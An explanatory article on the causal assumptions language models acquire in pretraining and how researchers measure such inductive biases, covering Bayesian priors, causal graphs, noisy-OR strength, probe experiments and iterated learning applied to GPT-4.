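# Assumptions about causes and explanations that neural networks acquire in pretraining

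## What is an inductive bias, and how can pretraining create one?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents, a stage they call pretraining. After pretraining, the network favours some conclusions over others that fit new evidence just as well. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. Some inductive biases concern whether two events are causally linked, which one caused the other, and how reliably it does so. These biases affect what the model concludes from anything it learns later, whether from further training or from a document in its prompt.

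Every learner needs such preferences. As Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning Which Features Matter*, any finite set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many rules, so the examples alone can't determine which rule to learn. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, define inductive bias slightly more broadly, as every factor other than the data that influences the solution a network finds. In practice the two definitions coincide, since anything that pushes a network towards one solution amounts to a preference for it.

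Take a learner that reads a thousand maintenance logs from a factory. In every log a valve opens and, a minute later, a pump stops. Perhaps the open valve stops the pump. Or perhaps a fall in pressure further up the pipe opens the valve at once and stops the pump a minute later, in which case the valve has no influence on the pump. Both hypotheses predict exactly these logs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what happens next:

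P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

P(hypothesis) is the prior, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(evidence | hypothesis) is the likelihood, the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. P(evidence) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to 1.

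Suppose the learner starts with a prior of 0.8 that the valve stops the pump and 0.2 that falling pressure does both, and the logs have a likelihood of 0.3 under each hypothesis. The posterior for the valve is then (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8, and the posterior for the pressure is 0.2. These are the same as the priors because equal likelihoods cancel, whatever their value. Another thousand logs of the same kind would not change the probabilities, and a learner with the opposite priors would reach the opposite conclusion from the same logs.

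The learner's probabilities do change when evidence is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Say an engineer opens the valve by hand and the pump keeps running. If that outcome has a probability of 0.1 when the valve really does stop the pump and 0.8 when the pressure is responsible, the odds in favour of the valve fall from 4:1 to 1:2, and its probability falls from 0.8 to one third. If the valve's prior had been exactly 1, the test would not have changed it, because the pressure hypothesis would have had a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. A prior of zero acts as a hard bias, which excludes some solutions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses the term soft inductive bias for one that leaves every solution available and ranks them. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a discussion of language models as evidence about human language,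 places large neural networks nearer the soft end and compares their biases to Bayesian priors. The comparison is about how the networks behave, since an engineer could not open one and find a number such as 0.8 stored in it.

### Causal graphs, interventions and causal strength

Researchers draw hypotheses like those about the pump as causal graphs, in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. One graph for the factory is valve → pump. The other is valve ← pressure → pump, where pressure is a confounder, meaning a third factor that influences both variables and so makes them correlate.

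A confounder matters because observing a variable and setting it can give different results. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses the example of ice cream sales and crime, which rise and fall together, although hardly anyone expects a ban on ice cream to reduce crime. The notation do(X) means setting X from outside. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y when X happens to occur, while P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone makes X occur. In the graph, do(X) removes every arrow that points into X and leaves the others in place. The engineer intervened in this way by setting the valve by hand, which cut the link from pressure to valve, so a single trial could provide evidence that a thousand logs could not.

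Psychologists who study how people judge causes mostly use a simpler problem, with one candidate cause and one effect. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, set out its mathematics. The most direct measure is the contingency, written ΔP:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

They illustrate the weakness of ΔP with two imaginary experiments on mice, each with 60 injected and 60 uninjected animals. In the first, 30 of the uninjected mice and 36 of the injected mice express a certain gene. In the second, which uses a different chemical and a different gene, the numbers are 54 and 60. ΔP is 0.1 in both experiments, yet the first chemical seems to have changed only six of the 30 mice that would otherwise not have expressed the gene, while the second seems to have changed all six.

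Causal strength captures this difference. It is the probability that a cause, acting alone, produces its effect, and the usual way to define it is a model called noisy-OR. Let w0 be the probability that background causes produce the effect and w1 the probability that the candidate cause does. If each has its own independent chance to act, the effect fails to appear only when both fail, so with the candidate cause present:

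P(effect) = 1 − (1 − w0)(1 − w1)

Without the candidate, the probability of the effect is w0. Subtracting this from the probability with the candidate present gives ΔP = w1(1 − w0), so w1 = ΔP / (1 − w0). For the mice, this gives 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. If the candidate instead prevents the effect, the probability with the candidate present is w0(1 − w1), because the effect occurs only when the background produces it and the candidate fails to stop it.

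Both measures assume that the arrow from cause to effect exists, and a small value does not show that it is absent. For example, Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite an estimate of about 0.00083 for the ΔP of smoking on lung cancer, though the link is well established. To decide whether the arrow exists, a Bayesian learner compares the graph with the arrow to the graph without it, using a prior over graphs. Statisticians often give all graphs the same prior, or give complicated graphs a lower one.

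The same learner also needs expectations about how strong causes are. In experiments on human judgement, Lu (2008) found support for a model in which people expect causes to be few and individually strong. The choice of formula for estimating strength also depends on an assumption about how causes combine. ΔP is the right estimate if their effects add, and w1 is the right one if they act independently, as in noisy-OR. So a learner can have defaults about which arrows exist, how strong they are and how several causes combine, and a language model could in principle acquire any of them.

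### Biases from design and biases from data

Part of a network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, the fixed plan of its layers and connections. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small filter at every position, so it favours local patterns from the start. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, does not inherently represent word order, so engineers have to add position information to its input. The training objective also contributes to the bias. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each word only from the words before it. Training therefore presents any relation between words in only one reading direction.

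The other source of inductive bias is data. Before training, a network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) are usually random. Pretraining replaces them with values that suit one body of material, and later learning starts from those values. Bencomo and colleagues measured how much the starting weights can matter compared with the architecture. They trained 430 small networks of four types using meta-learning, a procedure that trains a network on many related tasks to find starting weights that let it learn a new task quickly. One task was to infer a concept, such as "red and striped", from a few labelled objects. With five examples and random starting weights, accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 63.5% to 73.4%, depending on the architecture and the format of the input. With meta-learned weights, accuracy after a single step ranged from 82.3% to 85.8% across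 the same architectures and formats. They also cite earlier work in which a network with meta-learned weights learned a new linguistic rule from 100 examples, while the same architecture had otherwise needed about 20,000.

These networks were tiny, and meta-learning directly optimizes for good starting points, which ordinary pretraining does not. All the architectures also did badly on tasks very different from those they were trained on. Still, the experiment shows that the same architecture can have very different biases depending on its previous training.

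In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) pretrained a transformer with 300 million weights on 150 billion tokens that contained no human language. Each training sequence came from a new, randomly drawn causal system, in which a few dozen hidden variables update one another over time and emit one byte per step. Since no system appeared twice, memorising was useless, and the network could reduce its errors only by inferring from the start of a sequence what kind of system had produced it. In their formulation, the best possible predictor follows Bayes' rule. It weights every candidate system by its prior, which the training data supply, times its fit to the sequence so far, then averages the predictions. They then froze the weights and fed the network Wikipedia articles in six languages. Its prediction loss fell from 8 bits per byte, the level of random guessing,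 to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes of text.

Real language influenced the prior indirectly, because the two researchers selected their training configuration by how well it transferred to natural text. But the network itself had seen no natural text before Wikipedia, and had learned its expectations about sequences from other data. On a smaller scale, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes a first phase of 2,000 training steps on strings of matched brackets, meant to give a model a weak preference for nested structure before it sees any English.

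A model can represent a feature without relying on it. Warstadt and colleagues found that RoBERTa, an early language model, could represent grammatical features after fairly little pretraining, but came to favour them over superficial cues with some regularity only after about 30 billion words. A model might likewise represent the difference between "before" and "because" long before it relies on that difference to draw conclusions.

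### From pretraining to a finished assistant

It is hard to tell from a finished assistant whether pretraining created a given bias, because the model has also gone through several later kinds of training. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024) describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, the model predicts tokens (words or pieces of words) across a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through later steps, together called post-training. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. When that data consists of examples of good answers to instructions, the step is called instruction tuning. Developers often also use reinforcement learning, which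 rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly.

Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, is an example of how much data each stage of training can use. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the version with 7 billion weights was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens and then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens from a second mix of data. Its reasoning variant was then trained on about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other language models, then on about 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), counts midtraining as part of building the base model, so a bias in the base model could have come from midtraining rather than the first 6 trillion tokens. Because other models wrote the worked examples, post-training could also pass on those models' habits of reasoning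 about causes, and testing only the finished model would not reveal this.

The cleanest way to check where a bias arose is to put the same question to a model at each stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions, using the Olmo and Apertus families because their developers released the weights after every stage of post-training. Makers of leading commercial models rarely do this, so a result from a commercial chat model alone can show that a bias exists but not at which stage it arose.

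A model can also learn without changing its weights. If the prompt contains a few solved examples, an autoregressive model will often continue the pattern on a new case, which researchers call in-context learning. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes this as an approximate Bayesian update in which pretraining supplies the prior and the prompt supplies the evidence. If so, even with the thousand factory logs in the prompt, the outcome would still depend on what the model had learned in pretraining.

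### Why text might teach causal defaults

Text is a skewed sample of the world's causal facts, since people often write about what causes what but seldom about events that are unrelated. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023) proposed this reporting bias as the main reason the GPT models of the time so readily inferred causal links, because phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore" are much more common in text than statements that two events are unrelated.

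In a hypothetical example of this distortion, 20 of 100 home remedies work, but writers mention 90% of those that work and only 10% of those that fail. Readers then see 18 successes and 8 failures. A learner that based its prior on this text would give a new remedy about a 0.69 probability of working, when the true rate is 0.2.

A model may also pick up a causal bias from word order. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) suspected that writers tend to name the cause before the effect, so a model could improve its predictions by treating whatever comes first as the cause. They searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for 40 familiar causal pairs, such as smoking and cancer. When both words of a pair appeared within 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77% of the time. This is a moderate tendency in a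 small set of well-known pairs. They also had to use the Pile as a stand-in for the training data of Llama 2, the model they later tested, because that data is not public.

The count shows that the pattern exists in text, but not that models learn it in pretraining, and the literature sometimes goes beyond the evidence on this point. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) treats it as known that models have internalised the cause-first pattern and reuse it. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, are more careful and call reporting bias one possible explanation. Their caution is justified because some models, notably the Qwen series, make the opposite error and decline to infer a causal link even when the context supports one. Reporting bias alone would not predict this, and Zhao and colleagues suggest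 that instruction tuning may have made those models more conservative. Gao and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning had made the GPT models worse. The claim that causal defaults come from pretraining text is therefore a hypothesis that needs to be tested on base models and through experiments that change the text itself.

### A default can be right

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that whether an inductive bias helps or hurts depends on the truth about the problem. A bias is therefore not necessarily an error. If valves stop pumps in 80 of every 100 factories with logs like these, a learner with a prior of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, and it will be right 80 times if it always blames the valve. In an industry where the figure is 10 in 100, the same learner would be wrong 90 times if it always blamed the valve.

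Time order supports both a sound default assumption and an unsound one. If X came before Y, then Y did not cause X, since effects never precede their causes, and a model benefits from assuming this. Concluding that X caused Y is the post hoc fallacy. That guess may still be right more often than not in texts whose authors mention two events together because one led to the other. It fails in raw logs, tables of observations and lists of side effects, where events follow one another for many different reasons.

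## How can a bias be measured if it is written nowhere in the model?

Researchers infer a network's inductive biases from its behaviour. They give the model evidence that leaves a question open and record how it answers. In one method, developed to study grammar, they train the model on examples that fit two rules equally well, then test it on cases where the rules disagree. In another, developed to study physics and board games, they train it on many small datasets and check whether it generalises as a proposed theory would predict. In a third, they repeatedly feed the model's answers back to it until the answers reflect only its prior assumptions and no longer depend on the original evidence. Researchers have used this third method to estimate GPT-4's assumptions about how strong causes are.

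### Training on ambiguous examples

For an ambiguous test, researchers build a dataset in which two rules give every example the same label. To study RoBERTa, Warstadt and colleagues made 20 such datasets by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five superficial ones. In one dataset, every sentence labelled 1 has its main verb in the "-ing" form and has "the" somewhere before "a". Sentences labelled 0 have neither property. A model that sorts these sentences perfectly could be using the verb or the word order. In the test sentences, an "-ing" main verb always appears with "a" before "the", so the two rules give different labels. A model that labels these sentences 1 is using the verb.

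The researchers summarised each result as a correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical rule. A score of 1 means the model always followed the rule, −1 means it always followed the superficial cue, and 0 means it had no consistent preference. Because the score means little if a model can't detect one of the features, the researchers also ran control tasks in which only one feature predicted the label, and left out models that failed them. They built the test sentences from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by recognising a familiar sentence frame.

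To measure how strong a preference was, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. Like the result of the engineer's trial with the valve, these sentences are more likely under one hypothesis than the other. The more of them a model needs before it switches to the grammatical rule, the higher its initial odds on the superficial rule. The analogy is loose because fine-tuning does not follow Bayes' rule exactly.

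Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. On fully ambiguous data, the twelve new models mostly followed the superficial cues. The models trained on 1 billion words switched to grammar when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training sentences contradicted the cue. Those trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those trained on 1 million never switched fully. When irregular past-tense verbs were paired with title case, 10 contrary sentences in 10,000 were enough for the public model to switch. Even that model often followed the superficial cue when nothing contradicted it.

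All of these were base models that went through the same fine-tuning, so the differences between them arose before it. But they differed in more than the amount of text. The public model was also trained on news and web pages, while the others were trained only on Wikipedia and books, and the researchers allowed smaller networks for the smaller datasets.

The later paper *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) examined what determines which rule a model adopts. It started from a known failure of BERT, another early language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet other researchers had recovered information from BERT about who did what with more than 90% accuracy. The training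 data also gave some evidence that this information mattered, since a tenth of the examples with shared words contradicted the shortcut.

Lovering and colleagues proposed that the deciding factor is how easily the model can extract each feature. To measure this, they trained a classifier to detect the feature from successively larger blocks of labelled examples and added up, in bits, the cost of its prediction errors along the way. This sum is the feature's minimum description length, or MDL. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low MDL. They then compared the two features by a ratio:

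relative extractability = MDL(shortcut) / MDL(correct rule)

A ratio above 1 means that the correct rule is easier to extract than the shortcut. The study tested 20 pairs of a correct rule and a shortcut, such as subject-verb agreement and sentence length, and varied the share of training examples that contradicted the shortcut from 0% to 50%. The higher the ratio, the better the fine-tuned model followed the correct rule, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. When the correct rule was easier to extract, models learned it even from data that fit both rules equally well.

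This suggests that pretraining creates a bias partly by making some features easier to use than others. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. They suggest training the model further to make a feature easier to extract, then repeating the test.

The pattern also appears in fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively when a certain feature was present and negatively when it was absent. When that feature was easy to extract, the model learned to rely on it even if 1% or fewer of the training prompts contradicted the competing shortcut. When the feature was hard to extract (the number of spaces in the prompt), half of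 the prompts had to contradict the shortcut. The experiment used small models and one shortcut at a time, so it is weak evidence about the much larger reinforcement learning runs behind current assistants.

Researchers can also put the ambiguous examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples and then a new case to label. In one prompt, the reviews labelled 1 were all positive and about films, and those labelled 0 were all negative and about restaurants. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then showed whether it used sentiment or topic. Both versions showed a strong bias toward sentiment.

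The two models disagreed when the task involved pairs of texts, such as a passage and a question about it. The original GPT-3, davinci, tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while text-davinci-002, which was also instruction-tuned, tended to use the meaning. Si and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning had exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. But the models' pretraining data also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which stage of training made the difference.

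A strong preference also persisted despite explicit instructions. Without instructions or explanations, text-davinci-002 followed the feature that was not the dataset's usual focus in 30.5% of the deciding cases. An instruction to use that feature raised the figure by 24.2 points, to about 55%, and explanations after each example raised it by 33.8 points, to about 64%. The instruction made almost no difference for davinci.

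Ambiguous tests compare only the rules their designers thought of. If a model uses a third rule that usually agrees with one of them, its score will look like a preference for that one. These experiments also don't directly test assumptions about causes, but the design would be easy to adapt. For example, a researcher could fine-tune a model on stories in which the event mentioned first is always the cause, then test it on stories that mention the effect first.

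### The inductive bias probe

A causal theory usually makes claims about more than one pair of features. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for a whole theory, called an inductive bias probe. It defines a world model as a rule that assigns each input to a state containing everything that matters for the answer. If a pretrained model has learned this rule, it should generalise from a few new examples as though only the state mattered.

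Their simplest case is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each symbol in a sequence moves it one step left, one step right, or not at all. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it at position 2, so they have the same state. The researchers pretrained networks to predict the next symbol in such sequences. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences, and recorded its predictions for sequences it had not trained on. They did this 100 times, each time starting from the pretrained weights and drawing new random labels.

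A single run does not reveal much, because a small dataset can allow several reasonable guesses. The information is in the pattern across runs. Sequences that end at the same position should get the same prediction whatever the labels happen to be, and sequences that end at different positions often should not. Vafa and colleagues score both:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

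A network that gave every sequence the same label would respect state perfectly without distinguishing one state from another, so both scores are necessary. The researchers rescaled them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

On the five-position line, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, the transformer scored about 0.70 for respecting state with or without pretraining, while its score for distinguishing it fell from 0.84 to 0.62 after pretraining.

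Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason for the Othello result. The networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike when both allowed exactly the same next moves. Pretraining had rewarded them only for predicting the next move, which does not require knowing the whole board. Something similar might happen with text if two causal situations usually lead to the same wording, though this experiment did not test that.

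#### Orbits without a law of gravity

In their main experiment, they simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² (the share of variation they accounted for) above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next, so they treated these quantities as the state.

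Since the state now consisted of continuous numbers, the researchers could not just check whether two inputs had the same one. They made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of the state, fine-tuned the transformer on each, and compared it with an "oracle", a simple learner given the true state as input. If the transformer had generalised from Newtonian quantities, it would have made similar predictions for two orbits whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

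They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet. Then they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its answers. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², so force grows with both masses and falls with the square of the distance. For five random samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance. The search found the correct law all five times from the oracle's answers, so the task was possible.

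The network had therefore learned to predict orbits very accurately without acquiring a preference for the mechanism that produced them. It had trained only on simulated orbits, so later training on human instructions can't explain the result. The result could still have come from the particular way the researchers set up the network.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the set-up explains much of the network's failure to find the force law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so before training, neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, the network had only a rough map of space. Because the force depends on distance, a network without a good map has little chance of finding the law. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates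 as continuous numbers and added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from building up.

They then changed how far back the network could look. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path, much as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of gravitational force. A short window forces the network to work with the current position and the one before, which are all that Newton's laws need. The dataset was simpler, with one planet and a fixed sun, and finding force in the network's representations doesn't show that it would generalise by Newton's law on new tasks. Still, the result makes it hard to blame next-token prediction alone for the original failure.

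Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 observations, only ten of which included the size of the force, and had to predict it for the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so the result suggests that a model can have learned a law and still not apply it to unlabelled numbers. But five solar systems are too few for a full probe, and better models have long since been released.

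The probe improves on a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activations, by testing whether the network uses that information when it learns something new. Its main limitation, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the researcher has to propose the theory first. A low score rules out that theory but doesn't show what the network uses instead. To apply the probe to the factory, a researcher would propose the graph valve ← pressure → pump, make up new outcomes that depend on the pressure, and see whether the model generalised from the pressure or from the valve.

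### Iterated learning

Iterated learning can estimate an entire prior without a list of candidate rules. It works like the game in which children whisper a message down a line. Each child's version is the next child's evidence, and after enough children the message reflects their shared expectations more than the original. Researchers first used it to model how languages change between generations, and psychologists later adapted it to measure people's priors.

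Let h be a hypothesis and d the data. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner sees the last data and draws a hypothesis from its posterior, p(h | d).
2. The experimenter draws new data from p(d | h), using the hypothesis that the learner just gave.

To see why this reveals the prior, suppose that in some round the hypotheses already follow the prior, p(h). The data drawn from them then have the probability p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h), summed over all hypotheses. The learner sees these data and draws again. The probability that it now draws a particular h is the following sum over all possible data:

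Σ p(h | d) p(d) = Σ p(d, h) = p(h)

The first step holds because p(h | d) p(d) is the joint probability of d and h. The second holds because summing the joint probability over all values of d gives the probability of h. So if the hypotheses follow the prior in one round, they also follow it in the next. The chain also approaches the prior from any starting point, provided it can eventually get from every hypothesis to every other and does not simply cycle. This procedure is a Gibbs sampler, which samples from a joint distribution by redrawing each variable in turn from its distribution given the others. Here the two variables are h and d.

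In the factory example, the influence of the starting point fades within a few rounds. The learner has a prior of 0.8 that the valve stops the pump, and the data in each round are one trial by the engineer. The pump keeps running with probability 0.1 if the valve is responsible and 0.8 if the pressure is. If the chain starts from a trial generated under the pressure hypothesis, the most misleading start possible, the probability that the learner names the valve is 0.46 after one round, 0.65 after two, 0.74 after three, and within 0.01 of 0.8 after six. A chain that starts from the valve hypothesis also converges to 0.8, but from above.

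#### GPT-4's prior on causal strength

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied this procedure to GPT-4 without changing its weights. Each round was a new prompt, and a short program generated the data for the next one. For causal strength, they reused an experiment psychologists had run with people. The prompt asked GPT-4 to imagine being a researcher at a biotechnology company, studying whether a protein affects a gene's expression. The prompt then gave the number of DNA fragments that had the gene turned on, out of 16 without the protein and another 16 with it.

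GPT-4 estimated how many of 100 fragments not exposed to the protein would have the gene on. It also estimated in how many of 100 fragments with the gene off the gene would turn on if they were exposed to the protein. Dividing these numbers by 100 gives estimates of w0, the strength of the background causes, and w1, the strength of the protein. In a second version, the protein could only prevent expression, so for the second estimate GPT-4 judged how many of 100 active genes the protein would turn off.

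The program put the two estimates into the noisy-OR formula, or its counterpart for preventive causes, and drew new counts from the resulting probabilities. For example, if GPT-4 had answered 30 and 70, the probability of expression would be 0.3 without the protein and 1 − (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.79 with it. The next prompt might show 5 of 16 fragments active without the protein and 13 of 16 active with it.

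Zhu and Griffiths ran 25 chains of 12 rounds from each of four starting pairs of values for w0 and w1: (0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.7), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7). According to their statistical test, the answers had stopped changing by round 7 when the protein could cause expression and by round 8 when it could prevent expression. They took the distribution of answers in round 12 as GPT-4's prior.

They compared this prior with two others. A uniform prior treats all strengths as equally likely. The "sparse and strong" prior expresses the expectation that Lu had proposed for people, that causes are few and individually strong. For a cause that produces its effect, it is:

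p(w0, w1) ∝ e^(−α(w0 + 1 − w1)) + e^(−α(1 − w0 + w1))

The first term is largest when w0 = 0 and w1 = 1, meaning that only the candidate produces the effect, and the second is largest when w0 = 1 and w1 = 0, meaning that only the background does. The number α sets the strength of this expectation, and α = 0 gives the uniform prior. Zhu and Griffiths used α = 5, a value from earlier work with people, which makes either extreme about 74 times as probable as the middle point, where both strengths are 0.5. For a preventive cause, both peaks have w0 = 1, since there must be an effect to prevent, and the candidate either always prevents it or never does.

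To find out which prior best described GPT-4, they collected new judgements with the same cover story, using groups of 8, 16 or 32 fragments. They built a Bayesian model with each prior and compared its predictions with GPT-4's answers. In the table, a higher correlation and a lower root-mean-square error indicate a better fit.

| Prior in the Bayesian model | Correlation, cause produces effect | Error, cause produces effect | Correlation, cause prevents effect | Error, cause prevents effect |
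|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| From GPT-4's own chains | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The sparse and strong prior fitted worst on every measure, so GPT-4 did not share that expectation, at least not as strongly as Lu's model assumes. The prior from the chains fitted best on three of the four measures. Its advantage over the uniform prior was small when the protein could cause expression, so much of GPT-4's behaviour in that case could be predicted without assuming any particular expectation about causal strength.

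Zhu and Griffiths also conclude that GPT-4's prior closely resembles the human one. They compared plots of the two by eye, because they had the human results only as figures. Four other cover stories gave similar-looking plots for causes that produce their effects. The resemblance is plausible, but comparing plots by eye doesn't measure how close it is. The method can at least detect differences from people. In another of their experiments, GPT-4 estimated the lengths of Egyptian pharaohs' reigns more realistically than people, who tend to guess too high.

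### When the chain does not reveal a prior

The derivation assumes that the learner draws its answer at random from its posterior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show what can happen if the learner calculates an answer instead. They looked at another of Zhu and Griffiths's experiments, in which GPT-4 saw the results of 10 coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The chains ended up near 0% or 100% heads, as they had with people. If this were GPT-4's prior, it would mean that GPT-4 expected almost every coin to land the same way every time.

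Suppose a model has no prior bias about coins and scales up the observed proportion, so that 3 heads in 10 becomes 30 in 100. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. The program then draws 10 new flips with a 30% chance of heads. On average it gets 3 heads again, but any one round may give 2 or 5, and the model's next estimate matches that count. If the count reaches 0 or 10, the chain is stuck, because the model then predicts all tails or all heads in every later round. Every chain eventually gets stuck. Since the average number of heads across chains stays the same from round to round, the share of chains that end at all heads must equal the starting proportion. Starting from 3 heads in 10, 30% of chains end at all heads and 70% at all tails.

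The outcome looks like a strong prior toward biased coins, although the model had no prior about coins. Cui and Yu call this a false prior. They test for it by running the chains from different starting values and comparing where they end, because the calculating model's results depend on the starting value, whereas a Gibbs sampler's eventually do not.

They tested six models this way. GPT-4o mini behaved like the calculator, and its share of all-heads endings matched the prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every start, and none of these distributions was concentrated at the extremes. Those of the two Claude models centred on a fair coin, while Llama's leaned towards tails. When the question was how long a man of a given age would live, all six models settled on similar distributions wherever they began, so the same model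 can calculate on one question and sample on another.

GPT-4o's coin-flip chains always ended at all heads, whatever the start, which by the rule should mean that the model was sampling from a prior. But Cui and Yu think it was probably calculating too and avoided predicting zero heads, which left only one of the two traps. The test therefore gives good evidence that a chain has not found a prior when the result changes with the starting value, but weaker evidence that it has found one when the result stays the same.

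Cui and Yu tested neither causal strength nor the original GPT-4, but the same problem could arise there. A model that only reported the proportion of active fragments in the unexposed group would drift towards a w0 of 0 or 1, for the same reason as with the coin. One could check for this by comparing chains from Zhu and Griffiths's four starting pairs, but their published prior pools all 100 chains. That prior had only a small advantage over the uniform prior, as one might expect if GPT-4 was mostly reporting frequencies. However, it predicted the new judgements about preventive causes noticeably better, as measured by correlation, which is harder to explain if GPT-4 was only calculating proportions.

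Even a model that does sample may not have a single consistent set of beliefs to sample from. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) studied chains in which a language model redraws one variable at a time given the others. If the model's answers for different variables are inconsistent with each other, the chain still settles on one distribution, as long as every value keeps some probability. That distribution is a compromise and need not match any of the answers. In iterated learning, the experimenter's program supplies half of the process. If the program uses noisy-OR while the model assumes that causes combine in some other way, a similar mismatch arises, and the chain would settle on something other than the model's prior.

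Choi and colleagues also found that post-training can affect such chains. They asked two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to draw random numbers from simple distributions, such as whole numbers from 0 to 99. For the base model, redrawing the numbers one at a time corrected much of the error in its first answers. The instruction-tuned version had an additional bias that carried over into its chains.

GPT-4's prior on causal strength may not have come from pretraining, because GPT-4 was a chat model. Zhu and Griffiths say it is unclear how a model would acquire such a prior from human text. Running the same chains on a base model would help settle whether the prior comes from pretraining, if the base model can answer the questions in a usable form.

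## Do models report causes that the evidence does not support?

Language models often report causes that the evidence does not support. In experiments, they have rated useless treatments as effective, turned correlations into causal headlines, and labelled unrelated events in a news story as cause and effect. How often they do this depends on the model and the wording of the request. Some of the answers that researchers count as errors are also defensible. Most of the models tested had already been trained as assistants, so the studies do not show whether the tendency comes from pretraining or later training.

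### Rating a treatment that makes no difference

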